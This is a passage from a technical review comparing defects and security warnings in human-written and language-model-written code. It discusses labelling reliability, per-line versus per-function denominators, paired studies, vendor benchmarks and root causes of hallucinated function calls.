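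Improta and colleagues inspected a random selection of warnings and found no rule that systematically misfired, but they didn't estimate how many warnings were false. They argue that false warnings affect all authors equally and so cancel out in comparisons. This works if the rate of false warnings is the same for all authors. Suppose a rule gives 1,000 warnings for human code and 500 for a model's. If 30% are false in both, 700 and 350 real defects remain, and the ratio is still two to one. If 80% are false in the human code but only 30% in the model's, 200 and 350 remain, so the model's code has more defects. They acknowledge this risk for rules that interact with an author's style, such as `protected-access`.

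### Language models as labellers

A language model can work through as much code as an analyser and can also read error messages and docstrings. The researcher gives the model the category definitions and the defective code in a prompt and asks for a label. People label a sample of the same defects so that the researcher can check the model's answers.

Nogueira and colleagues used this method for their 86,726 compilation and runtime errors. Two experts first labelled 600 of them separately. Their agreement, measured by Jaccard index, was about 0.8 for compilation errors and, measured by kappa, about 0.62 for runtime errors. They then discussed their disagreements and used the agreed labels to test the classifiers. The chosen classifier, GPT-4.1-mini, matched those labels exactly in 81% to 91% of cases, depending on the language and the kind of error. Asking it to reason first raised its best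 score to 92%, for compilation errors in C++, but lowered several others.

The classifier had to match labels that the experts had already discussed, whereas the experts' figures describe their agreement before discussion, so these scores don't show that the classifier was more reliable than the experts. The task was also relatively easy because the researchers left out programs that ran but gave wrong answers. They did so because a labeller has no error message for such programs and must work out what they should have done.

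The classifier also underused the category "Other". People had put 25 compilation errors in the sample there, but the classifier's published scores imply that it labelled only 13 of them that way. Nogueira and colleagues take the small size of "Other" as a sign that their taxonomy fits the errors well. This is weak evidence, since a classifier that forces unusual errors into familiar categories would also keep "Other" small.

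*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested six models on documents with planted defects, such as the nonexistent type `JSONRPCErrorError`. The models were given the same definitions and examples as the human labellers. The labellers agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.92, but no model exceeded 0.57 against their labels. Three models nevertheless came close to the human estimate that 68% of the documents were defective. One of these, GPT-5.4-mini, had a kappa of only 0.48, which means it disagreed with the labellers about more than a fifth of the documents, but its false alarms and misses roughly cancelled out.

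The models were better at identifying invented functions and false facts than broken logic or misuse of real functions. People found such misuse in 40.4% of the documents, but no model found it in more than 28.6%. A defect profile based on the models' labels would understate how common this misuse is.

Several models can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that a label is correct. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026), which classifies performance improvements rather than defects, describes a pilot in which two models labelled each change. The researchers accepted a label if both models agreed, but an audit suggested that 10% of the accepted labels were wrong. They later used three models and kept any label that two of them chose, with no human review afterwards.

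How often people agree with a model's labels can also depend on how they check them. In *Learning from Past Mistakes* (2026), an industrial case study of AI-assisted defect analysis, a joint review confirmed 91% of the labels for failure type and 88% for origin, but some of the reviewers had helped produce those labels. When a manager who hadn't been involved relabelled 55 defects without seeing the originals, agreement was 85% for failure type and 80% for origin, with kappas of 0.84 and 0.76. The researchers rightly treat this blind check as their main evidence.

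### Correcting a biased count

If a classifier's mistakes follow a pattern, researchers can use a hand-labelled sample to correct its totals. For example, GPT-4.1-mini tended to label segmentation faults in C++ programs "out of bounds", meaning the program had read past the end of a list or similar structure. The system reports a segmentation fault, with little explanation, when it stops a program for touching memory it isn't allowed to use, and running out of memory or endless recursion can also cause one.

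Experts had labelled 33 errors in the C++ runtime sample as out of bounds. The classifier's published scores imply that it found 32 of these and wrongly gave nine other errors the same label. Its recall, the share of real cases it found, was 32/33 = 0.97. Its precision, the share of its out-of-bounds labels that were right, was 32/41 = 0.78.

In the full set of C++ runtime errors produced with the basic prompt, the classifier labelled 970 of 1,616 as out of bounds. About 970 × 0.78 = 757 of those labels should be right. Since they represent only 97% of the real cases, the corrected count is:

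970 × 0.78 / 0.97 = 780

This lowers the category's share from 60% to 48%. The same calculation raises the count of recursion errors from 130 to about 188, because the classifier missed almost a third of them in the sample. Out-of-bounds errors are still the most common kind, but they outnumber recursion errors by about four to one instead of more than seven to one. Nogueira and colleagues applied this correction to every category and found that the overall trends did not change.

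The corrected count is still uncertain because the precision estimate comes from only 41 labels. The true precision could reasonably be between 0.63 and 0.88, which would put the count between about 630 and 880.

The correction also assumes that the classifier makes the same mistakes throughout the data. The sample is balanced by programming language but not by the model that wrote the code. If one model's programs ended in more segmentation faults, the classifier would probably overcount that model's out-of-bounds errors more than the others', and a single correction for all models would leave that bias in place. Comparing models properly would require a hand-labelled sample for each.

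### Which comparisons survive

Random labelling mistakes make authors look more alike than they are. In the invented benchmark at the start, wrong loop bounds and unhandled edge cases caused 75% of model A's failures and 15% of model B's. Suppose a labeller misses a fifth of the defects that belong in this category and wrongly adds a fifth of those that don't. The category's share becomes 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% for A and 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 29% for B. The gap shrinks from 60 points to 36, but A and B still clearly differ. A real gap of 5 points would shrink to 3, and a slightly different labelling error rate for one of the models could hide or reverse it.

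A larger sample doesn't correct wrong labels. With hundreds of thousands of warnings, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, and significance tests don't account for labeling errors. El Emam and Wieczorek warn that chi-square tests, which researchers often use to check whether defect type is related to another variable, can be quite misleading when the types are unreliable.

Broad categories are more reliable because many disagreements are between similar types. When El Emam and Wieczorek merged Assignment with a similar type, Data, the lower of their two kappas rose from 0.66 to 0.73. Merging can't help if one questionable rule assigns most of the defects in a category, as with Interface in C.

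Comparisons are therefore most trustworthy when the differences are large, the categories are broad, and the authors' code is in the same language and was labelled by the same analyser or classifier. Researchers should also check that the difference remains after removing the most common rule, and inspect a sample of each author's labels by hand. A gap of a few points between two specific types, or between ODC profiles from different languages, is too unreliable to show who writes which defects.

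## Human and model defects on the same tasks

People and language models usually write different programs, so a difference between their defects may come from the task rather than the author. To address this, Improta and colleagues took 787,562 human-written functions from about 34,000 public GitHub repositories (285,249 in Python, 221,795 in Java and 280,518 in C) and had three models write each one again from its signature and docstring, in one attempt. The same analysers then examined all four versions. Their earlier, smaller comparison, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025), covered only Python and Java.

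DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder wrote code in all three languages. The third model was GPT-3.5 for Python and Java. The researchers took its functions from an existing dataset that contained no C, so for C they used gpt-oss-20B, a newer OpenAI model. When gpt-oss-20B rewrote 1,000 of the Python functions and 1,000 of the Java ones, its versions were longer than GPT-3.5's, and the Python ones triggered more warnings.

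Pairing controls for the task but not for working conditions. The human programmers knew the rest of their project, and they or their colleagues may have revised a function many times before it entered the dataset. The models had only the signature and a docstring averaging about 25 tokens in Python and Java and 39 in C. Improta and colleagues attribute the differences they found to authorship, but some could come from the missing context or from comparing the models' first drafts with finished human code.

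The study counts warnings from static analysers as defects, and many of these warnings concern maintainability. It doesn't check whether any function is correct. That would take tests for nearly 800,000 functions, which don't exist. A function that computes the wrong result in tidy code therefore gets no warnings, and neither does an empty one.

### Shorter functions and the choice of denominator

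The models' functions were about half as long as the human ones. These are the average numbers of lines, without blanks and comments:

| | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 12.8 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Java | 14.1 | 9.0 | 7.6 | 6.8 |
| C | 26.4 | 14.5 | 7.1 | 12.5 |

The models' functions also had fewer branches. Improta and colleagues think the models left out things that people had included, such as error handling, edge cases and checks on parameters. They didn't measure this directly, but it is easy to see how it could happen. Here is an invented human function that loads a program's settings:

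```python
def load_settings(path):
    if not os.path.exists(path):
        return dict(DEFAULTS)
    with open(path) as f:
        try:
            settings = json.load(f)
        except ValueError:
            raise SettingsError(path)
    return {**DEFAULTS, **settings}
```

A model that knew only the name, the parameter and the docstring "Load the settings from a file" might write:

```python
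def load_settings(path):
    with open(path) as f:
        return json.load(f)
```

Pylint, the Python analyser in the study, has a rule against opening a text file without naming its character encoding, and both versions break it. The human version also breaks a second rule by raising a new error without linking it to the original one. The human function therefore has two warnings in nine lines, and the model's has one warning in three lines, which gives the model the higher rate, at 333 warnings per thousand lines compared with 222. Pylint gives no warning about the most important difference, which is that the model's version crashes when the file doesn't exist.

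The same reversal appears in the study's Python results. Human code had 429,247 warnings in 285,249 functions, or 1.50 per function. The three models averaged 1.26. Dividing by the average lengths gives:

human: 1.50 / 12.76 × 1,000 = 118 warnings per thousand lines

average model: 1.26 / 6.56 × 1,000 = 192 warnings per thousand lines

The average model therefore had 16% fewer warnings per function but 63% more per line. The same calculation for all three languages gives:

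| | Human, per function | Average model, per function | Human, per 1,000 lines | Average model, per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 1.50 | 1.26 | 118 | 192 |
| Java | 0.91 | 0.79 | 65 | 101 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.84 | 30 | 74 |

These densities are approximate because they combine published averages, and the average lengths leave out functions that the tools couldn't parse. Ignoring Pylint's rule about names that begin with an underscore would also reverse the Python comparison per function, to about 0.8 for people and 1.1 for the average model.

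The better denominator depends on why the models' functions are shorter. If a model does the same job in half the lines, warnings per function are the fairer measure, because a project needs one such function whoever writes it. If the model's function is short because it does only half the job, counting per function gives the model a lower warning count for leaving work out. Counting per line corrects for the smaller amount of code, but it doesn't count the missing half as a defect. Nobody tested the functions, so the study can't show which case is more common.

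Longer functions tend to have more warnings, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in human-written Java. The number of paths through a function also correlated with warnings, at about 0.49, but that correlation fell to 0.13 once the researchers adjusted for length. Comparing warnings per function therefore tends to favour the human or model that writes shorter functions.

Averaging the models hides large differences between them. In Python, GPT-3.5's code had about 95 warnings per thousand lines, DeepSeek-Coder's had 198 and Qwen2.5-Coder's had 279. Cotroneo and colleagues concluded in 2025 that models were much worse than people at Java, because on average they wrote 22,000 more functions with at least one warning. But DeepSeek-Coder wrote 79,000 more, GPT-3.5 wrote 2,000 more, and Qwen2.5-Coder wrote almost 16,000 fewer, so the conclusion applies only to DeepSeek-Coder.

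The 2026 paper makes a similar overstatement when it describes the volume of defects as comparable in C but substantially higher for models in Python and Java. In its own counts, two of the three models had fewer warnings than people in each of those two languages.

### Defect profiles in three languages

Improta and colleagues used six ODC types. One of them, Function/Class/Object, is a later name for Function and here covers flaws in how a function or class is organised. The most common types were:

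| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Python | Interface (over 56%) | Assignment, for all three models |
| Java | Algorithm (48%) | DeepSeek-Coder: Function/Class/Object (33%) and Checking (31%). GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder: a more even spread |
| C | Interface | Interface, for all three models |

In C, Interface made up between 34% and 48% of each author's warnings. In each of Python and C, a single rule produces much of the Interface total. The human profile in Java is easier to interpret because many rules contribute to it. The most frequent Algorithm warnings concerned methods with too many branches (15,435) and objects created inside loops (14,351).

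Part of the Java difference follows from length. Some Algorithm warnings flag methods with too many branches, and the models' Java methods had about 40% fewer paths than the human ones. If the models had written longer methods, they might have had more of these warnings. Their lower share of Algorithm warnings therefore doesn't show that they are better at algorithms.

DeepSeek-Coder's profile reflects a different habit of wrapping a single requested function in a small class. Its Python code had 64,279 warnings about classes with too few public methods, and its Java code had 41,669 about fields that should be declared constant because their values never change. These are mostly design faults that wouldn't make a program fail. Its C code had 17,010 warnings for ignoring return values that report whether a function succeeded. These matter more because, for example, a program that requests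 memory and uses it without checking that the request succeeded may crash when none is left.

Assignment defects lead in Python largely because the models declared parameters and never used them. A model has to copy the signature it receives, but a short docstring may not explain what each parameter is for. A person who knew the project would be less likely to leave a parameter unused.

Improta and colleagues describe the human profile as typical of mature code and the models' as repetitive boilerplate. The evidence fits this description, but it doesn't show that maturity depends on the author. Developers may have added branches to many of the human functions over time, to handle special cases after users reported problems. Comparing the models' code with people's first drafts from the same docstrings would show how much of the difference disappears without those later changes.

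### Command injection, leaked information and memory

Semgrep's security warnings carry numbers from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). The shares of functions with at least one such warning were:

| | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

The kinds of weakness differed more than these totals. The following table gives the number of warnings for some of the weaknesses with the clearest contrasts:

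| Weakness | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python: command injection (CWE-78) | 2,243 | 13,419 | 10,908 | 7,300 |
| Python: unsafe handling of XML (CWE-611) | 267 | 4,587 | 6,372 | 3,500 |
| Python: missing check for unusual conditions (CWE-754) | 13,157 | 1,539 | 528 | 8,214 |
| Java: sensitive information in logs (CWE-532) | 3,736 | 6,915 | 30,031 | 9,271 |
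| Java: active debugging code (CWE-489) | 1,948 | 5,700 | 17,533 | 4,700 |
| C: buffer overflow (CWE-120) | 29,164 | 22,454 | 16,786 | 14,231 |
| C: race condition (CWE-362) | 3,089 | 5,231 | 6,593 | 3,739 |

(Some counts are rounded to the nearest hundred.)

In Python, GPT-3.5's code had six times as many command-injection warnings as code written by people. The XML weakness involves documents that refer to other files. A program that follows these references without checking them may fetch a private file from the server and show it to an attacker.

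Human-written code had most of the warnings about missing checks for unusual conditions, and these made up about half of its Python warnings. Semgrep rates almost all of them as informational. Without them, GPT-3.5's total would be three times the human total instead of 1.6 times.

Most of the Java surplus involves programs revealing information. While debugging, a developer may print an error's full details, including file names and internal values, and then remove the line before release. Models often left such lines in. Logs and debugging code account for 62% of DeepSeek-Coder's security warnings in Java. The harm depends on what the program prints and who can read it.

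C has a weakness that Python and Java largely prevent, because C programs manage memory themselves:

```c
char name[16];
strcpy(name, input);
```

The first line reserves 16 bytes, and the second copies a string into them without checking its length. The string needs one extra byte to mark its end, so anything longer than 15 characters overwrites whatever comes next in memory. An attacker can sometimes use this to take over the program. Half of the security warnings for human-written C concerned this kind of overflow.

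Semgrep also grades its warnings by severity. In Java, people had 889 warnings in the two highest grades and Qwen2.5-Coder had 1,409, while GPT-3.5 had about seven times as many as people and DeepSeek-Coder almost eleven times. In C, people had the most. Dividing by the approximate number of lines, as before, changes the comparison again:

| Author of the C code | High-severity warnings | Per 1,000 lines |
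|---|---|---|
| Human | 13,565 | 1.8 |
| gpt-oss | 5,941 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 6,580 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 11,491 | 5.8 |

All three models had fewer high-severity warnings than people, but they also wrote much less code. Per line, gpt-oss had slightly fewer warnings than people, Qwen2.5-Coder had about as many, and DeepSeek-Coder had three times as many. The lower totals may come partly from missing features. For example, a model that leaves out the step that copies a text can't overflow a buffer there. Qwen2.5-Coder's total is also low because 16% of its C outputs were empty or unparseable, and Semgrep can't detect weaknesses in those.

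The models' code had fewer overflow warnings than human code but more race-condition warnings. This kind of race condition arises when a program checks a file and then opens it, because another program can replace the file between the two steps. C code from DeepSeek-Coder and gpt-oss also had about twice as many command-injection warnings as C code written by people.

### Veracode's tests of newer models

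Veracode, which sells software security products, has tested models since 2025, and the figures in this part are its own. In each task, a model completes a piece of code that could be either secure or insecure, and Veracode's own static analyser then checks the result (Security Today, *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks*, 2025). The prompts contain no instruction about security (Vonk, *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, 2026). The tasks use Python, Java, C# and JavaScript and cover four weaknesses.

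One is SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. Another is weak cryptography. The third, cross-site scripting, occurs when a website displays a visitor's text without making it harmless, so a script in a comment runs in other people's browsers. The fourth is log injection. If a program writes "Login failed for" followed by the name a visitor entered, a name containing a line break can add a false entry to the log.

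Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives average pass rates of 87% for cryptography and 83% for SQL injection, but 15% for cross-site scripting and 12% for log injection. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) reported that these pass rates had barely changed since 2025. By October 2026, the average across all tasks had risen from 56% to 62%, and Veracode (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared first place at 73%.

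Most of that gain must have come from log injection, because results for cryptography and SQL injection did not change and cross-site scripting rose from 15% to 18%. An average over four weaknesses can improve while models remain poor at one of them, which is an argument for publishing results by category.

Small changes in these figures mean little. Veracode tested 11 models on 80 tasks in its summer round, or five tasks for each combination of language and weakness if they were spread evenly. The October round included 18 models, so part of the change may come from the choice of models. Vonk also notes that Veracode didn't state in its announcement how many tasks each category contained.

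Veracode originally found a serious weakness in 45% of model-written solutions, while the paired study found a security warning in 8% of GPT-3.5's Python functions. The two figures have different denominators because every Veracode task offers an opportunity for a particular weakness, whereas most functions in ordinary repositories don't involve a database or a web page. A company could use the higher figure to judge the risk in a login form and the lower one to estimate how many warnings to expect across a project.

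Veracode's results also have no human baseline. A 15% pass rate shows that models are bad at preventing cross-site scripting, but not that they are worse than programmers given the same unfinished code and no reminder about security. The paired study does compare people and models on SQL injection. In Python, people and each of the three models had about 1,200 to 1,300 warnings, although the models wrote about half as many lines.

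### Model-written code in real projects

Researchers can also look for model-written code that developers have already accepted. In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched public GitHub projects for code with explicit signs of AI use. They compared it with human-written code of similar size in the same language and repository.

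In these projects, functions from AI tools averaged 8.2 statements, compared with 5.6 for human-written ones. Model-written code is therefore not always half as long as human code. The models in the paired study had one attempt at each function and no information about the project, while developers who work with an assistant can explain what they need, ask for missing cases and edit the result.

The warnings were also more alike. Mao and colleagues used the analyser CodeQL, which gave 12.8 warnings per thousand lines for AI-assisted code and 11.6 for human code. The three most common weaknesses were the same in both: values that a program stores but never uses, code that can never run, and error handlers that catch every kind of error. Unused values made up 32% of the weaknesses in AI-assisted code and 34% in human code.

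Security was different. AI-assisted code had about twice as many high-severity security warnings per thousand lines (0.93 against 0.46), although it had slightly fewer in the critical grade. The results varied greatly by language:

| High-severity warnings per 1,000 lines | AI-assisted code | Human code |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 4.02 | 1.14 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Python | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Java | 0.36 | 0.24 |
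| TypeScript | 0.08 | 0.79 |

TypeScript is JavaScript with added type declarations, so the projects sampled may be a bigger reason than the languages that models were much riskier than people in one and much safer in the other. The result for C also differs from the paired study, in which people had more high-severity warnings in total and two of the three models had about the same density as people. But Semgrep and CodeQL have different rules, and the two studies examined different code.

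Code from repositories shows what reaches users after people have rejected some suggestions and corrected others, so it is less suitable for measuring what a model does by itself. Mao and colleagues also had to infer which code was AI-generated, because most developers don't label it. Those who do may use AI differently from those who don't.

Other studies identify AI-written code in different ways. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) uses version-control records that name one of five coding assistants, and runs analysers on the code just before and just after each change. This separates the problems an assistant added from those already there, but the study misses AI-written changes that have no such record. In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a detector that can also find AI-generated code without such records. If the detector looks for features typical of models,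 though, it may miss the model-written code that most resembles human code and so exaggerate the difference between the two.

### CodeRabbit's 470 pull requests

CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) compares 320 pull requests that show signs of AI co-authorship with 150 that don't. This is another vendor's study, since CodeRabbit sells an AI code review tool. The study found 10.83 issues per pull request in the AI group and 6.45 in the other, about 1.7 times as many. In the AI group, logic and correctness problems were 75% more common, gaps in error handling nearly twice as common, and readability problems more than three times as common. No category of issue occurred only in the AI group.

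The comparison per pull request doesn't adjust for size. If the AI-assisted pull requests contained 68% more code, both groups would have the same number of issues per line. The AI-assisted pull requests could also have involved harder work. CodeRabbit acknowledges that it couldn't confirm who wrote the code and assumed that humans wrote the pull requests without signs of AI. Some of those probably contained AI-generated code. If AI assistance causes more issues, this would make the real difference larger than the reported one.

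The three designs compare as follows:

| | Improta and colleagues | Mao and colleagues | CodeRabbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task for people and models | Yes | No, but same repository and language | No |
| How they identify model-written code | They generated it | Signs of AI use in the repository | Signs of AI co-authorship |
| People could correct the model's code first | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unit | Function | 1,000 lines | Pull request |
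| Warnings or issues, models relative to people | 0.84 times in Python | 1.11 times | 1.68 times |

The ratios in the last row don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. Even within the paired study, the Python ratio goes from 0.84 to 1.63 when the unit changes from functions to lines. The paired design is the best of the three for comparing authors on the same request, while the repository design is better for estimating what a project will have to maintain. CodeRabbit's figures give some indication of the reviewer's workload, since a reviewer has to deal with a whole pull request whatever its size.

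### Claude Opus 4.8 and the idea of an AI profile

The models in the paired study are old, so Improta and colleagues built a benchmark, CQBench, on which to test newer ones. They started with 627,327 of their functions for which they had complete results, and kept a task if it passed several filters:

- At least two of the three models had written a version of reasonable size, meaning at least 10% of the human version by length or by a measure of how much the code contains.
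- Each of those models had at least three warnings.
- Those models had at least one ODC type or CWE class in common.
- The human version was valid code and did more than something trivial.

This left 27,346 tasks, about 4% of the total. The researchers then drew 600 of them, 200 per language, and gave them to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released in May 2026. As before, the model had one attempt at each and no additional instructions:

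| | Python: human | Python: Claude | Java: human | Java: Claude | C: human | C: Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a defect warning | 62.0% | 63.0% | 57.5% | 64.5% | 72.0% | 68.5% |
| Total defect warnings | 284 | 239 | 268 | 313 | 395 | 381 |
| Tasks with a security warning | 15.5% | 28.0% | 12.5% | 16.0% | 40.0% | 46.5% |
| Tasks with a high-severity security warning | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 14.0% |

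Claude's functions were almost as long as the human ones in Python (98.7%) and Java (94.9%), and 78.7% as long in C. Its ODC profile closely resembled the human profile, with no sign of DeepSeek-Coder's distinctive tendency to write classes. Over all 600 tasks, Claude's code had 933 defect warnings and the human code had 947. Counting warnings per line instead of per task makes little difference in Python and Java. In C, Claude's code had slightly fewer warnings than the human code but about 20% more per line.

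Claude's code still had security warnings on more tasks than the human code, 181 (30.2%) compared with 136 (22.7%). Most of the gap came from Python, where it was statistically significant. It was borderline in C and not significant in Java. Claude's code had 26 command-injection warnings in Python, compared with 8 for the human code, and 18 race-condition warnings in C, compared with 9. The earlier models' code also had more of both kinds of warning than the human code.

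The researchers chose tasks that had caused trouble, so these percentages don't describe Claude's ordinary code. Human-written code also had security warnings more often on these tasks than in the full dataset, at 15.5% versus 5.6% for Python and 40.0% versus 8.9% for C. For example, anyone writing code that runs an operating-system command can introduce a command injection vulnerability.

The selection may also work against Claude. The researchers kept tasks on which models had erred, whether or not the person had. If Claude tends to make the same mistakes as earlier models, it will do worse on these tasks than on the original functions overall, while the selection does not disadvantage the human author in the same way. Among all the original functions, the gap between Claude and people could therefore be smaller than 30.2% against 22.7%, or absent. A random sample of those functions would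 measure the gap better than CQBench can.

Even so, the result undermines the idea of a lasting "AI profile". In the original study, short functions and an unusual mix of ODC types seemed to distinguish models from people in general. Claude's Python and Java code had neither, although Claude worked from the same kind of prompt, with the same missing context and no revision. Those disadvantages therefore can't fully explain the earlier models' short functions. A team that learned to recognise AI-generated code by its short functions would probably miss code from newer models.

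The evidence for a persistent security difference is better because the difference appears in different kinds of study. Command injection was more common in Python code from all three earlier models and in code from Claude than in human code, and Mao and colleagues found more high-severity security warnings in AI-assisted code overall. But the difference varies by language, and it was measured by warnings, not successful attacks. The Claude result also comes from only one model, Opus 4.8. Repeating the test with models from several companies, giving them access to the whole repository and testing the results, would show whether the remaining difference comes from the models or from how little information they had about each task.

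## From defect category to root cause

Defects in the same category can have different root causes, as calls to functions that don't exist show. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation*, describe a case in which the model PanGu-α had to write part of a project it couldn't see. The project had a function called `generate_default_observer_schema_dict`, but the model called `generate_default_schema`, which didn't exist. The table sets this case beside two others, the last of them invented:

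| Call in the code | Why it fails | What could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| `generate_default_schema()` | The model never saw the name of the project's real function | Including the relevant file in the prompt |
| `table.append(row)` | The data library pandas removed this function in version 2.0, but much older public code still uses it | Naming the installed version and supplying its documentation |
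| `archive(report)` | The request was to "archive the report", and the project has both `archive_file` and `archive_record` | Saying which kind of archiving is meant |

All three calls fall under "nonexistent function" in the taxonomy by Tufano and colleagues. But naming the pandas version wouldn't have helped PanGu-α find a function that exists in only one project.

A single defect can have several plausible causes. In one commit that Tufano and colleagues examined, Gemini had written `__global` instead of `__global__` in CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming graphics chips. They suggest that the model imitated Python, a language it was better at. But OpenCL, another system for programming graphics chips, has a keyword spelled exactly `__global`. The model may have used that keyword by mistake, and nobody can tell from the code alone which explanation is right.

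### Testing a suspected cause

To show that a condition causes a kind of defect, a researcher has to change that condition, keep everything else the same and see whether the defect becomes rarer. Suppose a model often calls nonexistent functions when it works with a company's in-house library, and the company suspects that the model doesn't know what the library contains. It gives the model 100 tasks with four versions of the prompt. These results are invented:

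| Prompt | Programs that call a nonexistent function | Programs that fail for another reason | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| With a list of the library's functions | 8 | 27 | 35 |
| With an unrelated file of the same length | 38 | 16 | 54 |
| With a clearer request | 37 | 15 | 52 |

Adding the list of functions to the prompt reduces calls to nonexistent functions from 40 to 8. Adding the unrelated file hardly changes the number, so the improvement comes from the list's contents, not the prompt's added length. Missing context is therefore a cause of most of these errors, and unclear requests explain few, if any.

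Although 32 fewer programs call a nonexistent function, only 20 more programs work. The other 12 no longer crash at that call but fail later for another reason. A researcher who counted only the nonexistent calls would overestimate the benefit of the list.

### Causes that developers could see

Tufano and colleagues recorded a cause whenever one was clear from a conversation or an interview. They found 12 causes, which they attributed either to the model or to the user's prompt:

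| Attributed to | Cause | Issues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Losing track of a long conversation | 28 |
| Model | Inventing functions or other interfaces | 27 |
| Model | Ignoring instructions | 24 |
| Model | Six other causes | 37 |
| Prompt | Incomplete requirements | 43 |
| Prompt | Ambiguity | 24 |
| Prompt | Wrong instructions | 3 |

The model accounts for 116 of these issues (62%) and the prompt for 70 (38%). The conversations and interviews contained 638 relevant exchanges and passages, so the researchers could name a cause in at most about three cases in ten. Those cases are probably not typical. An incomplete requirement is easy to spot in a conversation because the user supplies the missing detail later, but researchers can't tell from a conversation that a model learned an obsolete function during training. The figures therefore don't show how much of the responsibility for all errors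 lies with models and how much with users.

Some causes are also more useful than others because they identify something a developer can change. "Losing track of a long conversation" does this, while "inventing functions" mostly restates the defect and could describe all three calls in the opening table. In one 20-exchange conversation, a developer asked ChatGPT to write tests for a file called `overlyComplexFunction.js`. ChatGPT had written the file earlier in the conversation, but it replied that it would have to make assumptions because it didn't have the details of the code. The developer could paste the file into a new conversation and ask again. If the tests were then correct on repeated attempts, the long conversation would be the likely cause. Three of the 20 people interviewed said that AI tools lose context during long conversations, often forcing them to start again, but nobody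 measured how much restarting helped.

Whether to blame the prompt or the model can be a matter of judgement. Sharifloo and colleagues describe a task that involved going through the addresses in a network. Claude Sonnet 4 skipped two addresses that networks reserve for special purposes, as Python programs conventionally do, and failed the tests. Llama 3.3 included every address, as the prompt literally asked, and passed. One labeller could record that Claude ignored its instructions, and another that the prompt should have mentioned the reserved addresses. Both labels identify a root cause, because the company that trains the model could have prevented the failure by making it more literal, and the person who wrote the prompt could have prevented it by being more explicit.

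### Hallucination and missing project context

Zhang and colleagues studied errors by six models on the 230 Python tasks in CoderEval, the benchmark Tambon and colleagues also used. The models are old and mostly small. They include GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Zhang and colleagues call ChatGPT, and a 350-million-parameter version of CodeGen. Zhang and colleagues use "hallucination" broadly, for any code that conflicts with the request (43.5% of cases), with public knowledge such as how a library works (31.9%) or with the project (24.6%).

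The researchers propose four causes:

- Flawed training data. One model read a settings file with `yaml.load`, which can be unsafe, instead of `yaml.safe_load`. About 256,000 lines of public Python code on GitHub use the riskier function.
- Poor understanding of the request. A docstring asked for a function that handles both `Time` and `LocalTime` values, and the model ignored the second kind.
- Missing or outdated knowledge. A model had to set up storage according to a specialised standard called OCFL and created the wrong files.
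- Too little information about the project, as in the case of PanGu-α.

These explanations are plausible, but most are based on reading the faulty code. The 256,000 lines gave a model many opportunities to learn `yaml.load`, but showing that they caused the error would require training the same model with and without them and comparing how often it used the unsafe function.

Zhang and colleagues tested retrieval-augmented generation as a remedy for missing project information. They cut each project's code into overlapping pieces of 20 lines, leaving out the correct answer and everything after it in the file. For each task, a program added to the prompt the ten pieces that shared the most words with the task description. ChatGPT's pass rate rose from 10.4% to 14.8%, or about ten more tasks out of 230. The other five models also improved, but DeepSeekCoder gained only about two tasks.

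The researchers then followed what happened to ChatGPT's individual results. (One program can contain several conflicts.)

| Original result | Cases | Correct after retrieval | Same kind of error | Different kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict with the request | 139 | 8 | 79 | 52 |
| Conflict with public knowledge | 48 | 2 | 35 | 11 |
| Conflict with the project | 88 | 7 | 52 | 29 |
| Correct | 24 | 17 | – | 7 |

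If missing project information was the cause, retrieval should have helped most with conflicts with the project. It corrected 7 of those 88 conflicts (8%), compared with 2 of the 48 conflicts with public knowledge (4%). The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance. Another 29 conflicts with the project turned into different errors, so most of the conflicts that left the category did not become correct programs.

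Retrieval also broke seven of the 24 programs that had been correct. Zhang and colleagues suggest that irrelevant retrieved code caused these failures. But if the model chose its tokens partly at random, as it did when the researchers built their taxonomy, running the original prompt again would also have broken some correct programs and fixed some faulty ones. Without such a repeat run, it is unclear how many of the changes the retrieved code caused.

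Missing context could still be a major cause despite the small improvement, because a search for shared words may fail to find the function the model needs. Retrieval could help when it found something useful. In one task, ChatGPT had called `self.items.popitem()` on an object that has no `items`, and after retrieval it correctly used the object's own `pop` function. A better test would put the right function into the prompt by hand. If the model still invented another one, missing context couldn't be the whole explanation.

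### Missing imports across languages and models

Researchers can also look for causes by comparing languages or models that already differ. This is weaker than an experiment because several things usually change at once, but it can rule out some explanations. The 86,726 errors that Nogueira and colleagues classified allow such comparisons, because seven models had attempted the same 1,651 contest problems in all four languages. All the models were older or fairly small, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and several open models. Each one wrote the same number of solutions in every language, which makes the counts comparable. With the basic prompt, the two most common types of compilation error were:

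| | C++ | C | Rust | Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
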